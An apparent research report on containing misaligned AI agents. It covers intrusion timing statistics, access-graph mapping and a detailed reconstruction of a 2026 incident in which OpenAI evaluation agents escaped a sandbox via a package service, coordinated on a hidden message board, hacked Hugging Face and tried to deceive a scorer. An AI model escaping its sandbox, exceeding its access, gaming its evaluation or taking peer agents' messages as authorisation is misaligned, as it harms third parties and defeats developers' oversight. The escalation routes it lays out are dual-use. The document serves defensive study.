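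Other omissions make intruders look more successful than they are. Unit 42 says that each of its cases had escalated until the victim's security team called for help. A team that stops an intruder in the first ten minutes has no reason to call, so the case never enters the sample. Unit 42 also acknowledges that its clients increasingly tend to be larger organisations with more mature security, and that it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends. That emphasis helps readers anticipate future attacks, but it makes the sample less representative.

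Breakout time has a similar problem, because it covers only the intruders who broke out. If four of ten intruders reach a second machine, after 10, 20, 30 and 56 minutes, and defenders stop the other six on the first, the average breakout time is 29 minutes. Only two of the ten have moved by then, so the average is not the time by which an intruder has about an even chance of having moved.

Now suppose defenders get faster and stop every intruder who is still on the first machine after 40 minutes. The slowest of the four never breaks out, so the average falls to 20 minutes even though the intruders are no faster. Faster defense could explain some of the fall in CrowdStrike's average from 48 minutes to 29, but better automation by criminals is at least as plausible.

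The security companies that published these figures all sell products or services that would help a worried reader. This may influence which numbers they put first, though it is no reason to think that they invent them. Palo Alto Networks led with the fastest quarter of cases and left the two-day median out of its announcement. CrowdStrike put the fastest breakout on record near the top of its announcement and offered the interpretation that "AI is compressing the time between intent and execution".

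Two of its competitors were less sure that AI was responsible. In its caseload, Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a faked video that the victim reported before it did any harm. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Unit 42 credits AI with speeding up attacks, but the scripts and messages it cites from its cases are consistent with the use of AI but do not prove it. It also concedes that its investigators cannot directly observe much of the activity, because it takes place on the criminals' own machines. The 2025 figures therefore describe people who had varying amounts of help from software, so they do not show how fast an AI agent would move on its own.

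### Which figures are useful for a model

The 14-day median is a poor estimate of how long a misaligned model could go unnoticed, because outside bodies or the intruders themselves revealed 48% of Mandiant's cases. The police and other companies would see no sign of a model that acts only inside its developer's network, and the model has no obvious reason to send a ransom note, so the developer would have to find it unaided.

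The 9-day median covers only intrusions that victims discovered themselves, so it leaves out those they missed until somebody told them. Victims would have discovered some of these anyway, since staff soon notice when they cannot open their files. If they would never have discovered any, the median for all cases would be close to the length of the longest intrusions that victims found on their own. So 9 days is more likely to be too short than too long for a defender of ordinary ability.

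An AI developer may differ from an ordinary defender because it can record every command an agent issues, whereas many of the companies in these reviews had lost or never kept the relevant logs. But dwell time depends on the defender as much as on the intruder, and complete records shorten it only if somebody examines them. In the Sophos cases, intrusions lasted longer at companies that called for help after an attack than at those the firm was already monitoring. A developer that wants to know the dwell time on its own network should therefore measure it. Mandiant advises companies to have a team imitate intruders and to time how long the security staff take to detect and respond. The exercise should include an agent that misuses a genuine account, because ordinary alarms are least likely to help in that case.

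As the comparison with North Korean workers suggested, the 122-day median remains a rough guide only for a model that mostly does its job while hiding a lasting goal.

The speed figures are more useful, because they show what computers and networks allow. An intruder has moved to a second system in 27 seconds, so a defender cannot assume that a model would need longer. One such case is enough to establish this, regardless of biases in the samples. The 29-minute average is much weaker evidence. It could be a rough starting point for estimating the speed of an agent that has escaped from a test, since that case is closest to an outside hacker, but not of one that maintains infrastructure and already has wide access.

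The times to data theft probably overstate how long a model would need. Human intruders sleep, and they wait for their victims to go home. Sophos found that 79% of data thefts and 88% of ransomware deployments happened outside the victim's working hours. Part of Unit 42's two-day median may be waiting time, which an agent could skip if it had no reason to think it was being watched more closely during the day. An AI-assisted intrusion that Unit 42 simulated reached data theft in 25 minutes. A simulation doesn't measure how often this would happen on a real network, but it is closer to what a model would do than an average over human criminals.

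## Mapping what the model's access can reach

Intruders who reached valuable data within an hour could do so because the machine or account they started from gave access to others. A defender can look for such connections before anything goes wrong, without guessing a model's goals or how quickly it would act. This means working out what the model could reach if it used every right it has and every credential it could find along the way.

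A list of the agent's permissions is not enough, because it shows only what the agent can reach in one step. The list may show that the agent's account can log in to a single test machine. If an administrator also logs in there, the agent may be able to reuse the traces of that login, as human intruders do, and the list would not show this. The abstract of the 2018 Black Hat Asia talk *Breaking the Attack Graph* said that attackers think in graphs (sets of points with links between them), while defenders had long thought in lists.

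### Points, links and reach

Each machine, account and store of credentials is a point on the map. A link runs from A to B if whoever controls A can take control of B, for example because A can log in to B as an administrator or can read B's credentials. Links can run in the opposite direction to ordinary use. When Alice logs in to her desktop, the link runs from the desktop to her account, because anyone who controls the desktop can act in her name.

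Privilege escalation is then a matter of following links until one leads to a point with more rights. To find the reach of a starting point *s*, the defender begins with a set that contains only *s* and keeps adding whatever its members link to:

R₀ = {*s*}, and Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ together with every point that some member of Rₖ links to.

The defender stops when a round adds nothing new. The reach is everything in the final set apart from *s*.

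Suppose an agent works in a sandbox that can use an internal package service, which supplies ready-made software. Forty worker machines install their software from the same service, so whoever controls the service can control them. The workers can all read one secrets store, a database that holds administrator credentials for three computing clusters. The sandbox's list of permissions has one entry, but its reach is 1 + 40 + 1 + 3 = 45 systems.

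| Change | Links removed | Systems still in reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 |
| 39 of the 40 workers lose access to the store | 39 | 45 |
| All 40 workers lose access to the store | 40 | 41 |
| The store no longer holds the clusters' credentials | 3 | 42 |
| The sandbox loses its link to the package service | 1 | 0 |

A clean-up that misses even one of the 40 workers achieves nothing, because the agent can still reach the store through that worker. The counts also don't reflect how much each system matters. The drop from 45 to 41 is small, but the four systems it protects are the store and the clusters, which are probably the ones the developer cares about most. Removing the sandbox's link to the service protects everything but leaves the agent unable to install software.

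The sandbox's link to the package service is weaker than the others, because permission to use a service gives control of it only if the service has a flaw or lets its users do too much. A cautious defender includes such links anyway, so the map shows the worst case.

When many agents run the same model, the defender should map what they can reach starting from all their accounts at once. Usually the combined reach is everything that any one of them could reach alone. It can be larger if a step requires approval from two accounts and two copies of the model hold one each. Mapping each agent separately would miss that route.

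### How far one stolen identity leads

In *Heat-ray* (2009), Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon applied this method to a real organisation. They studied what they called identity snowball attacks, in which an intruder uses the logins found on each machine to take over more machines.

The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are sets of accounts that share the same rights. About 4.5 million links showed who had logged in where, who belonged to which group, and which accounts and groups had administrator rights on which machines. The logins came from eight and a half days in March 2007. Most accounts had logged in to very few machines, but a small number had logged in to a great many.

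Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines that people used, 981 gave an intruder a route to more than 1,000 others. The researchers did not publish numbers above 1,000, for confidentiality, so the true reach may have been far greater. To find links to cut, their program estimated how many of the shortest routes between machines crossed each link, and proposed cutting the links that carried the most. An administrator accepted or rejected the proposals, and the program used these decisions to estimate which other links people could do without.

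After one round, the number of dangerous starting machines fell from 981 to 453, mainly because groups with thousands of members had administrator rights on some machines. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, 41 remained. Choosing the changes took less than three hours, though making them would take longer. The researchers doubted that the number could fall to zero, because accounts with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere.

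Simple rules did much worse. Removing administrator rights from 167 groups that had many members and rights on many machines left more than 503 of the 1,000 starting machines dangerous. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 776, and using both rules together left more than 240. A link's importance depends on what lies on either side of it, so a defender who looks only at the largest groups or the busiest accounts will miss some important links.

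The study covers one organisation, almost 20 years ago, and its reductions were calculated from the graph. A modern AI developer runs much of its work on clusters with different login systems, so the figure of 981 in 1,000 is not an estimate of its exposure. The more lasting result is that thousands of reasonable decisions about access can unintentionally create a network in which an intruder can get from nearly every machine to nearly every other.

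### Excess permissions and forgotten accounts

Recent measurements suggest that organisations still grant far more access than the work requires. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications written for Amazon's cloud and compared the permissions developers had granted with those the code appeared to use. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, but the code needed only 1,896. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed.

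The averages imply that a minority of the applications, 184 of them, held about 98% of all the permissions granted. Their developers had used wildcards, which grant every permission that fits a pattern, such as everything a storage service can do. Some of the smaller excesses were dangerous too. Ninety-three applications had permissions that would help an intruder gain further rights, but only 19 needed them. Twelve had permissions to interfere with logging or alarms, and none needed them.

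Agents use the same kinds of accounts and permissions as these applications, which are not agents themselves. Service accounts are also numerous, though their exact number seems to be unknown. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites the security vendor Entro Labs, which put the ratio of non-human to human identities at 144 to 1 in the first half of 2025, up from 92 to 1 a year earlier. It also cites a report by the analyst firm ESG that puts the ratio at 20 to 1, probably because the two firms counted different things.

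Employees' accounts get some attention when people join, change jobs or leave, but software has no leaving date to prompt a review of its accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a service account that somebody created for a project, gave access to a customer database and then forgot. An agent that found the account's credential would have permanent access to the data, and employees would probably not notice that the account was in use again.

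### Which links to cut, and what it costs

The principle of least privilege is to give each account only the rights its task requires. The risk is that someone may remove a right the task needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested this by running functions from their case-study applications with reduced permissions. In an emulator, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before, and on Amazon's real service 21 of 31 did. The researchers attributed only one failure to the reduced permissions, which occurred because their analysis had not followed a call through another company's software. They attributed most of the other problems to the test set-up.

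Some rights are easier to withdraw than others. Dunagan and colleagues found that administrators often kept rights over servers they no longer looked after, and logged in with powerful accounts for jobs they could have done more safely from their own machines. Automated scripts were another problem, because they used a single powerful account to log in to many machines. Rewriting one script to use a temporary account on each machine took fewer than 20 new lines of code.

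Least privilege is harder to apply when an agent is useful because of its broad access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude is now routinely given enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. One compromise is to have a person approve each risky step, but users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of its requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. When Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox that denied network access by default, requests fell by 84%. A fixed boundary can therefore make work faster as well as safer, provided the task can be done within it.

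Short-lived credentials limit how long a link exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends credentials that expire within minutes and permissions that apply to a single task. A password that an agent finds in an old log file then no longer works. Expiry hinders an agent that controls a machine less, because the agent can use each new credential as it arrives. Dunagan and colleagues tested a similar case by assuming that every credential disappeared immediately after its owner's login and that no login was repeated. An intruder who started from the median machine could still take over more than 700 others within a day, and more than 1,000 within four days. Expiry also means that an outage in the system that issues new credentials can stop legitimate work.

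Giving each agent its own identity prevents it from inheriting the other agents' rights. In a task-management application that Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Developers of 699 of the 789 applications gave all functions the same permissions. These applications had an average of 739 permissions, compared with 23 in applications with separate permissions for each function. Wildcards inflate the averages, and developers who separate permissions may be more careful in general, but sharing necessarily gives every function the permissions that any of them needs.

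Separate identities also make the logs clearer and let the defender revoke one agent's access during an incident without stopping the others. But they add to the accounts that companies already struggle to review, and it is unclear whose rights an agent should have. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions. If the agent acts through a service account, a user may be able to use it to reach things they could not reach directly. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) proposes checking that the user has a right to the service account before each request made through it, and recording both the user and the account.

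Network separation removes links between whole areas. For example, tests might run on one network and saved model weights sit on another, with no connection between them. Blocking outbound traffic by default similarly limits links to the outside world, because a machine can then contact only the addresses on an approved list. The list needs care, because approving an address allows everything the service behind it can do. One Anthropic product needed to contact the company's own servers to work, so Anthropic had allowed that connection. An outside researcher showed that the same connection could carry a user's files to someone else's account. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credential.

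Isolation can also hinder the defender. Companies that tried one of Anthropic's isolated products found that their security software could not monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Research may also slow down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's security and alignment work after the incident took substantial engineering effort and delayed frontier research.

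### Anthropic's changes to access and networks

Few AI developers have described how they restrict access on their own networks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, outlines a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Standing access remains in place whether or not anybody is using it. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some services shared by different parts of the company.

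Reducing standing access removes links on the map that lead directly to the most valuable points, and retiring shared services removes points where separate areas meet. Anthropic did most of this before July 2026, when it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused development of most new features.

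The announcement doesn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after the changes, so an outsider cannot judge how much a typical agent's reach has shrunk. A before-and-after count like the one in the Heat-ray study would be more informative than a list of measures and need not reveal any particular route. Anthropic also admits that its work on containing and monitoring agents overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A map of the company's own network would not have included the machines those models were running on.

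### Where maps fail

In the July incidents, a third party had mistakenly left internet access open, although the models' instructions said they had none. People were therefore unaware of a connection that the configuration allowed. The simplest way to find such an error is to try the connection. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic also reviewed its own recent evaluations and found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

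Unknown software flaws are harder to find, because there is no setting to check. Suppose the developer in the invented example has removed the sandbox's link to the package service, so the calculated reach is zero. If a flaw lets the agent out of the sandbox onto its host machine, and that machine can read the secrets store, the reach becomes 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The defender cannot list such flaws in advance, but can assume that each barrier in turn has failed and recalculate the reach. Wherever a single failure would let the agent reach something valuable, the defender needs another barrier. In the technical report on its incident, OpenAI describes two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and another around the cluster. The second layer helps only if the same flaw does not defeat both.

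When somebody uses an unknown link, the logs may show a connection between two systems that the map does not join. The defender then has to find out whether the map is out of date or somebody has found a new route.

Shared services can connect parts of a network that look separate. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents reached the internet through a package service that did. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model placed a software package in a public registry, and 15 systems it had never contacted downloaded it. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note from the law firm Lowenstein, argues that this was not ordinary lateral movement, since the model did not know of those systems. A map of the connections the model could make would have missed all 15. For each shared service, the defender needs to list who can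 add to it and who takes from it, then draw links from the first group to the second. If a harmless test file placed in the service turns up somewhere unexpected, the list is incomplete.

Even an accurate map goes out of date. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, followed the service identities of one organisation on Microsoft's cloud for about a year. The organisation had about 11,000 at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared later. One group of roughly 1,200 included 132 identities that repeatedly moved between sets of permissions, often with no direct way back to the previous set. Such an identity might have read-only access on the day of an audit and full control the following month. Parisel recommends judging it by the highest level of permission in its cycle. However, 88.7% of the groups stayed the same, and the study did not test whether the changing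 identities had caused any security incidents.

Comparing each day's map with the previous day's shows which links are new. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can together create a gap, even though each looks harmless to the person making it. The company is therefore building automated tests that regularly try to break the most important restrictions. These tests can reveal a link even when the records behind the map are wrong.

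The records may be wrong because an intruder has altered them. Dunagan and colleagues noted that a compromised machine could misreport who had administrator rights on it, so they took their login data from the central servers that issued the credentials. They studied only one organisation because the data amounted to instructions for breaking into it. An AI developer should keep its own map and the underlying data where its agents cannot read them.

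## Timing a real case: OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A map can show where a model could go, but not how long it would take or how soon anyone would notice. The most detailed public evidence on both comes from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, broke into Hugging Face, and later took administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research network. Both companies published accounts of what the agents reached and when. OpenAI also described what its staff decided at each warning, which victims of human intruders rarely make public.

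### The agents and their test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software using one particular flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a flag, a piece of text hidden inside the target. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact wording of the prompt.

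Many of the agents had a task that was probably impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their sandbox. Some had enough computing budget to run for several days.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

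OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents also lacked the standard instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI already ran monitors that read models' reasoning in much of its internal work, but it did not run them on these tests.

In a later experiment, adding the production instructions and software made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do this, but better evidence of how quickly such agents can gain access once they try and how a well-funded developer responds.

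### Three warnings before the break-in

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent needed online files for a spreadsheet task but its sandbox had no internet access. It tried to get out through OpenAI's internal package service and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a data file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own. This first message board did not require a break-in, because the agents could post with the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software.

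On 26 May, agents got the package service to pass their requests to outside addresses, which gave them internet access they were not supposed to have. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found some instances of forbidden internet access. This first warning did not reach the people who later had to respond to the compromise.

The second came a month later. At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day, a security tool detected a port sweep, a check of which services on a network will accept a connection. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to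 stop the run.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks, so a scan of the wrong network could look like a minor fault in the test. The same scan from an accounting program would probably have caused more alarm. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days and, from 29 June, could run their own commands on the service.

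The third warning came late on 4 July, when the agents overloaded the package service and caused an outage. While restoring the service the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's developer.

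The repair was fast, but it fixed only one piece of software. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents had internet access again, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

The rebuild had erased the notes and closed the known route, which would set back a human intruder considerably, but it could not undo what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and a later review found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. The agents therefore did not need the old notes to start the next board.

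### From one message to 700 attackers

The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files up to the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The board soon made a credential found by one agent available to all of them. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them. At 04:38 the next day, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal credentials, which were on the board 26 minutes later. Among the 533 agents that had already been active there for some hours, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% during the day.

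The agents also divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. But agents also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

A few agents refused to join the attack. Another recognised that it was outside its task and stopped, but resumed after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give permission. This supports the earlier concern about letting copies of a model approve each other's actions.

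At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Activity fell sharply, but other agents continued for another day and a half and gained further access. A defender who stopped only the coordinators would not have ended the intrusion.

### What the agents were after

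On 27 July, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline of the incident. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) had given much the same explanation when it first accepted responsibility on 21 July.

METR's investigators, who had access to the reasoning of about 1,300 agents, reached a different conclusion. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent most of their effort learning how the scoring system worked so they could deceive it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Some experimented with altering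 the records of their own actions.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it on the first night.

METR's explanation is more convincing, because the agents already had the answers. If getting the solutions had been their only goal, they would have had little reason to continue after 9 July. They continued until Hugging Face shut them out four days later because they were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, and so treated the task as unfinished. For defenders, this means that a model cutting corners to complete one task may not stop sooner than a model with a lasting aim.

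The evidence for their motive has limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company and METR agreed on the questions, but the company alone set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. Many of the agents' records were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are more dependable because they come largely from a copy of the board.

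### Inside Hugging Face

To Hugging Face, the agents were outside hackers. They started with the exposed user credentials and had to get from ordinary accounts into the company's internal systems.

Internal credentials were first disclosed at 04:38 on 11 July, but the agents could not run anything on Hugging Face's machines until 16:07, when one of them executed a command on a worker, a machine that processes datasets for the website. By 17:58, agents were running commands on several workers and had collected credentials for the company's cloud systems. During the evening, they gained full control of at least one underlying production machine. Around midnight, they obtained an administrator's view of a cluster, and early on 12 July they created workloads with extensive rights in another cluster.

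OpenAI says its agents went from running commands on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The escalation took up to about 24 hours if measured from the first disclosure of internal credentials. It took up to 43 hours if measured from the discovery of the exposed user credentials on 10 July, but the agents spent much of that time on failed attempts to use those credentials.

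Breakout time is equally hard to determine. The agents reached more workers within 1 hour and 51 minutes of the first command, but they apparently got into those workers from outside, the same way they got into the first worker. If breakout requires using a compromised machine to reach something beyond it, the breakout happened later that evening.

The agents then ran commands on 41 workers. They joined Hugging Face's private network at 22:59 on 12 July and were downloading source code less than two hours later, eventually taking four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets on its site. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

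Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, mainly from records on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. That rate combines many agents, so it does not show how fast any one of them worked, and it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

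Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. OpenAI had failed to recognise the same agents as a threat for much longer. Hugging Face may have had better detection, but it also had an easier decision. Nobody there had asked the agents to hack anything, so once staff saw the activity, they had no reason to think it might be legitimate.

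OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July, during its investigation, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them.

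### How long the agents went unnoticed

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The dwell time up to that point can range from about a week to three months.

| Clock starts | Date and time (UTC) | Time until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| First known file that an agent wrote to the package service | 20 April, 07:59 | 90 days |
| First message to other agents | 12 May, 17:06 | 68 days |
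| First use of the service to reach outside addresses | 26 May, 18:24 | 54 days |
| First administrator access | 26 June, 20:15 | 23 days |
| Internet access regained after the rebuild | 8 July, 00:06 | 11.5 days |
| First command run at Hugging Face | 11 July, 16:07 | 8 days |

If the first unauthorised connection beyond the sandbox counts as the break-in, timing starts on 26 May. But OpenAI's list of events also has a 4 June entry for the first use of the service to reach an arbitrary outside address, and starting there would shorten the total by nine days. OpenAI dates the incident from 8 July, although it asked METR to cover the period from 26 June because agents first gained administrator access then.

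The later start is defensible because OpenAI had rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and erased the board, so the agents had to find another way out. On that view there were two intrusions. The first lasted 9 days, from administrator access to the discovery on 5 July, and the second lasted 11.5 days. Both are close to the 9-day median for Mandiant clients that found intruders themselves. If the case were treated as one intrusion of 54 days, it would be among the longest 40% in Mandiant's data.

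Counting the activity before and after the rebuild as one longer intrusion gives a better measure of how well OpenAI understood what was happening. The agents used the same service for the same purposes in both periods, and some of those involved in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained in the meantime. Individual agents started and stopped, so the lifetime of any one of them is a poor measure of how long the problem lasted.

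The end of the dwell time is just as uncertain, because it depends on what counts as discovery. Somebody at OpenAI saw the unauthorised behaviour with little or no delay in May, and about a day after the agents first gained administrator access in June, but the company did not realise it needed to stop the tests until 19 July. Most of the delay came after the behaviour was visible to staff, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner. The June alert had already led responders to the right evaluation and service, so more sensors alone would not have solved this problem.

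The recorded starting points are the earliest that investigators could confirm, so further evidence is more likely to lengthen the dwell time than to shorten it. More evidence emerged after OpenAI and METR published their reports in August. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by outside researchers on 25 September, used public traces to identify many previously unreported agent behaviours. OpenAI's list has no entries for the six days before the 19 July alert, even though the company says agents were targeting its internal network during that time.

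### 19 July, hour by hour

The alert was for unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. It went off on a Sunday at 05:03 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises the alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store of credentials | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a host machine outside their container | 3 h 56 min |
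| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package service | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:11 | Agents delete some of the workloads they had created | 5 h 8 min |
| 17:34 | An agent captures the flag for its assigned task | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

Much of the escalation OpenAI listed for that day therefore happened after its own software had detected a problem. If responders had stopped the runs within two and a half hours, they would have acted before the first confirmed access to the secrets. That still would not have confined the agents to one system, because they had held administrator access to the package service on 13 July and left behind material that let others regain it.

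The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's account does not indicate that agents used them to interfere with the tool. But the delay endangered OpenAI's monitoring as well as its data, because after a few more hours responders could have been unsure whether to trust their alerts.

OpenAI does not report when a person first looked at the alert, so the 5 hours and 34 minutes may have been mostly waiting, or mostly work to find which of many running tests was responsible. A faster pager would shorten the wait but not the investigation. The full response took longer, since blocking new runs took until the day after the 17:37 stop and clean-up continued after that.

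The timing of the other events suggests that waiting may have played a part. The port-sweep alert on 27 June came on a Saturday, and the package service failed late on Saturday 4 July, a US public holiday. The escalation at Hugging Face also happened over a weekend. There is no sign that the agents chose these times, as human criminals often do. They ran continuously, so some of their activity was bound to fall when staff were away. After the incident, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day.

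The events in the table also come from at least two evaluation runs. One run used a different internal model, whose agents found administrator material that earlier agents had left in the package service. The host takeover at 15:59 therefore may not have depended on the secrets read at 14:43, and the 76 minutes between them do not measure how long one agent took to get from reading secrets to taking over a host.

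METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the sequence for 19 July comes from OpenAI, which had CrowdStrike check its key findings. The times OpenAI published are not flattering, although it had reasons to present its response favourably. They cover a single response, on a Sunday morning, by staff who had already seen two similar alerts and did not yet know that their agents had broken into another company.

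## Estimating how fast a model could expand its reach

On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read a store of secrets and took over a host machine hours after a security tool had raised an alert about them. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it before the agents get to something important. Containment is therefore a race, and the developer wins it if

detection time + response time < time the model needs to reach what the developer must protect.

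The strictest version of this test is to hold an intrusion to one machine, which means stopping it within the breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. A developer may be able to accept losing a test machine if the model can't get to the model weights or the monitoring system, and reaching those will usually take longer.

### Where the three times come from

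The model's expansion and the developer's response are both timed from the model's first unauthorised action. Detection time ends when somebody recognises that the action needs a response. A developer can measure this time in an exercise on its own network.

Response time includes telling the right people, deciding what to do and stopping the model. Deciding often takes the longest. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, software already raises alerts and carries out scripted responses, but human analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy. Since the July incident, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if staff meet both targets, up to an hour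 could pass between the alert and the pause.

The time the model needs is the hardest to estimate. For example, an access map shows how many links separate an agent's account from the model weights, and a trial on a copy of the network can show how long a model takes to cross them. If the agent's permissions already include the weights, that time is zero. Faster detection cannot help in that case, so the developer has to remove the access or require someone else's approval to use it.

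### The odds for two different targets

Suppose the time a model needs varies from one attempt to the next around a mean of *m*, and the chance that it has reached its target by time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*).

The term exp(−*t*/*m*) is the chance that the model has not got there yet, and it shrinks by the same proportion in every equal interval. Suppose also that a monitor needs 30 minutes to flag the first unauthorised action, staff use the full hour that OpenAI's targets allow, and the model then stops at once. The model has 90 minutes in total.

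For the first move to another machine, *m* can be set to 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals. For wide administrative control, it can be set to 13 hours, roughly how long OpenAI's agents took to gain it at Hugging Face after their first command there.

| Time until the model is stopped | Chance it has reached another machine | Chance it has wide administrative control |
|---|---|---|
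| 10 minutes | 29% | 1% |
| 60 minutes | 87% | 7% |
| 90 minutes | 96% | 11% |
| 5 hours 34 minutes, as on 19 July | Over 99% | 35% |
| 24 hours | Over 99% | 84% |

The same formula shows how quickly the developer must respond. Keeping the model's chance of success at 5% means stopping it within about 90 seconds to prevent the first move, or within about 40 minutes to prevent wide control. People cannot investigate an alert in 90 seconds, so stopping the first move is rarely realistic without an automatic barrier. A team that responds at any hour may realistically be able to prevent wide control.

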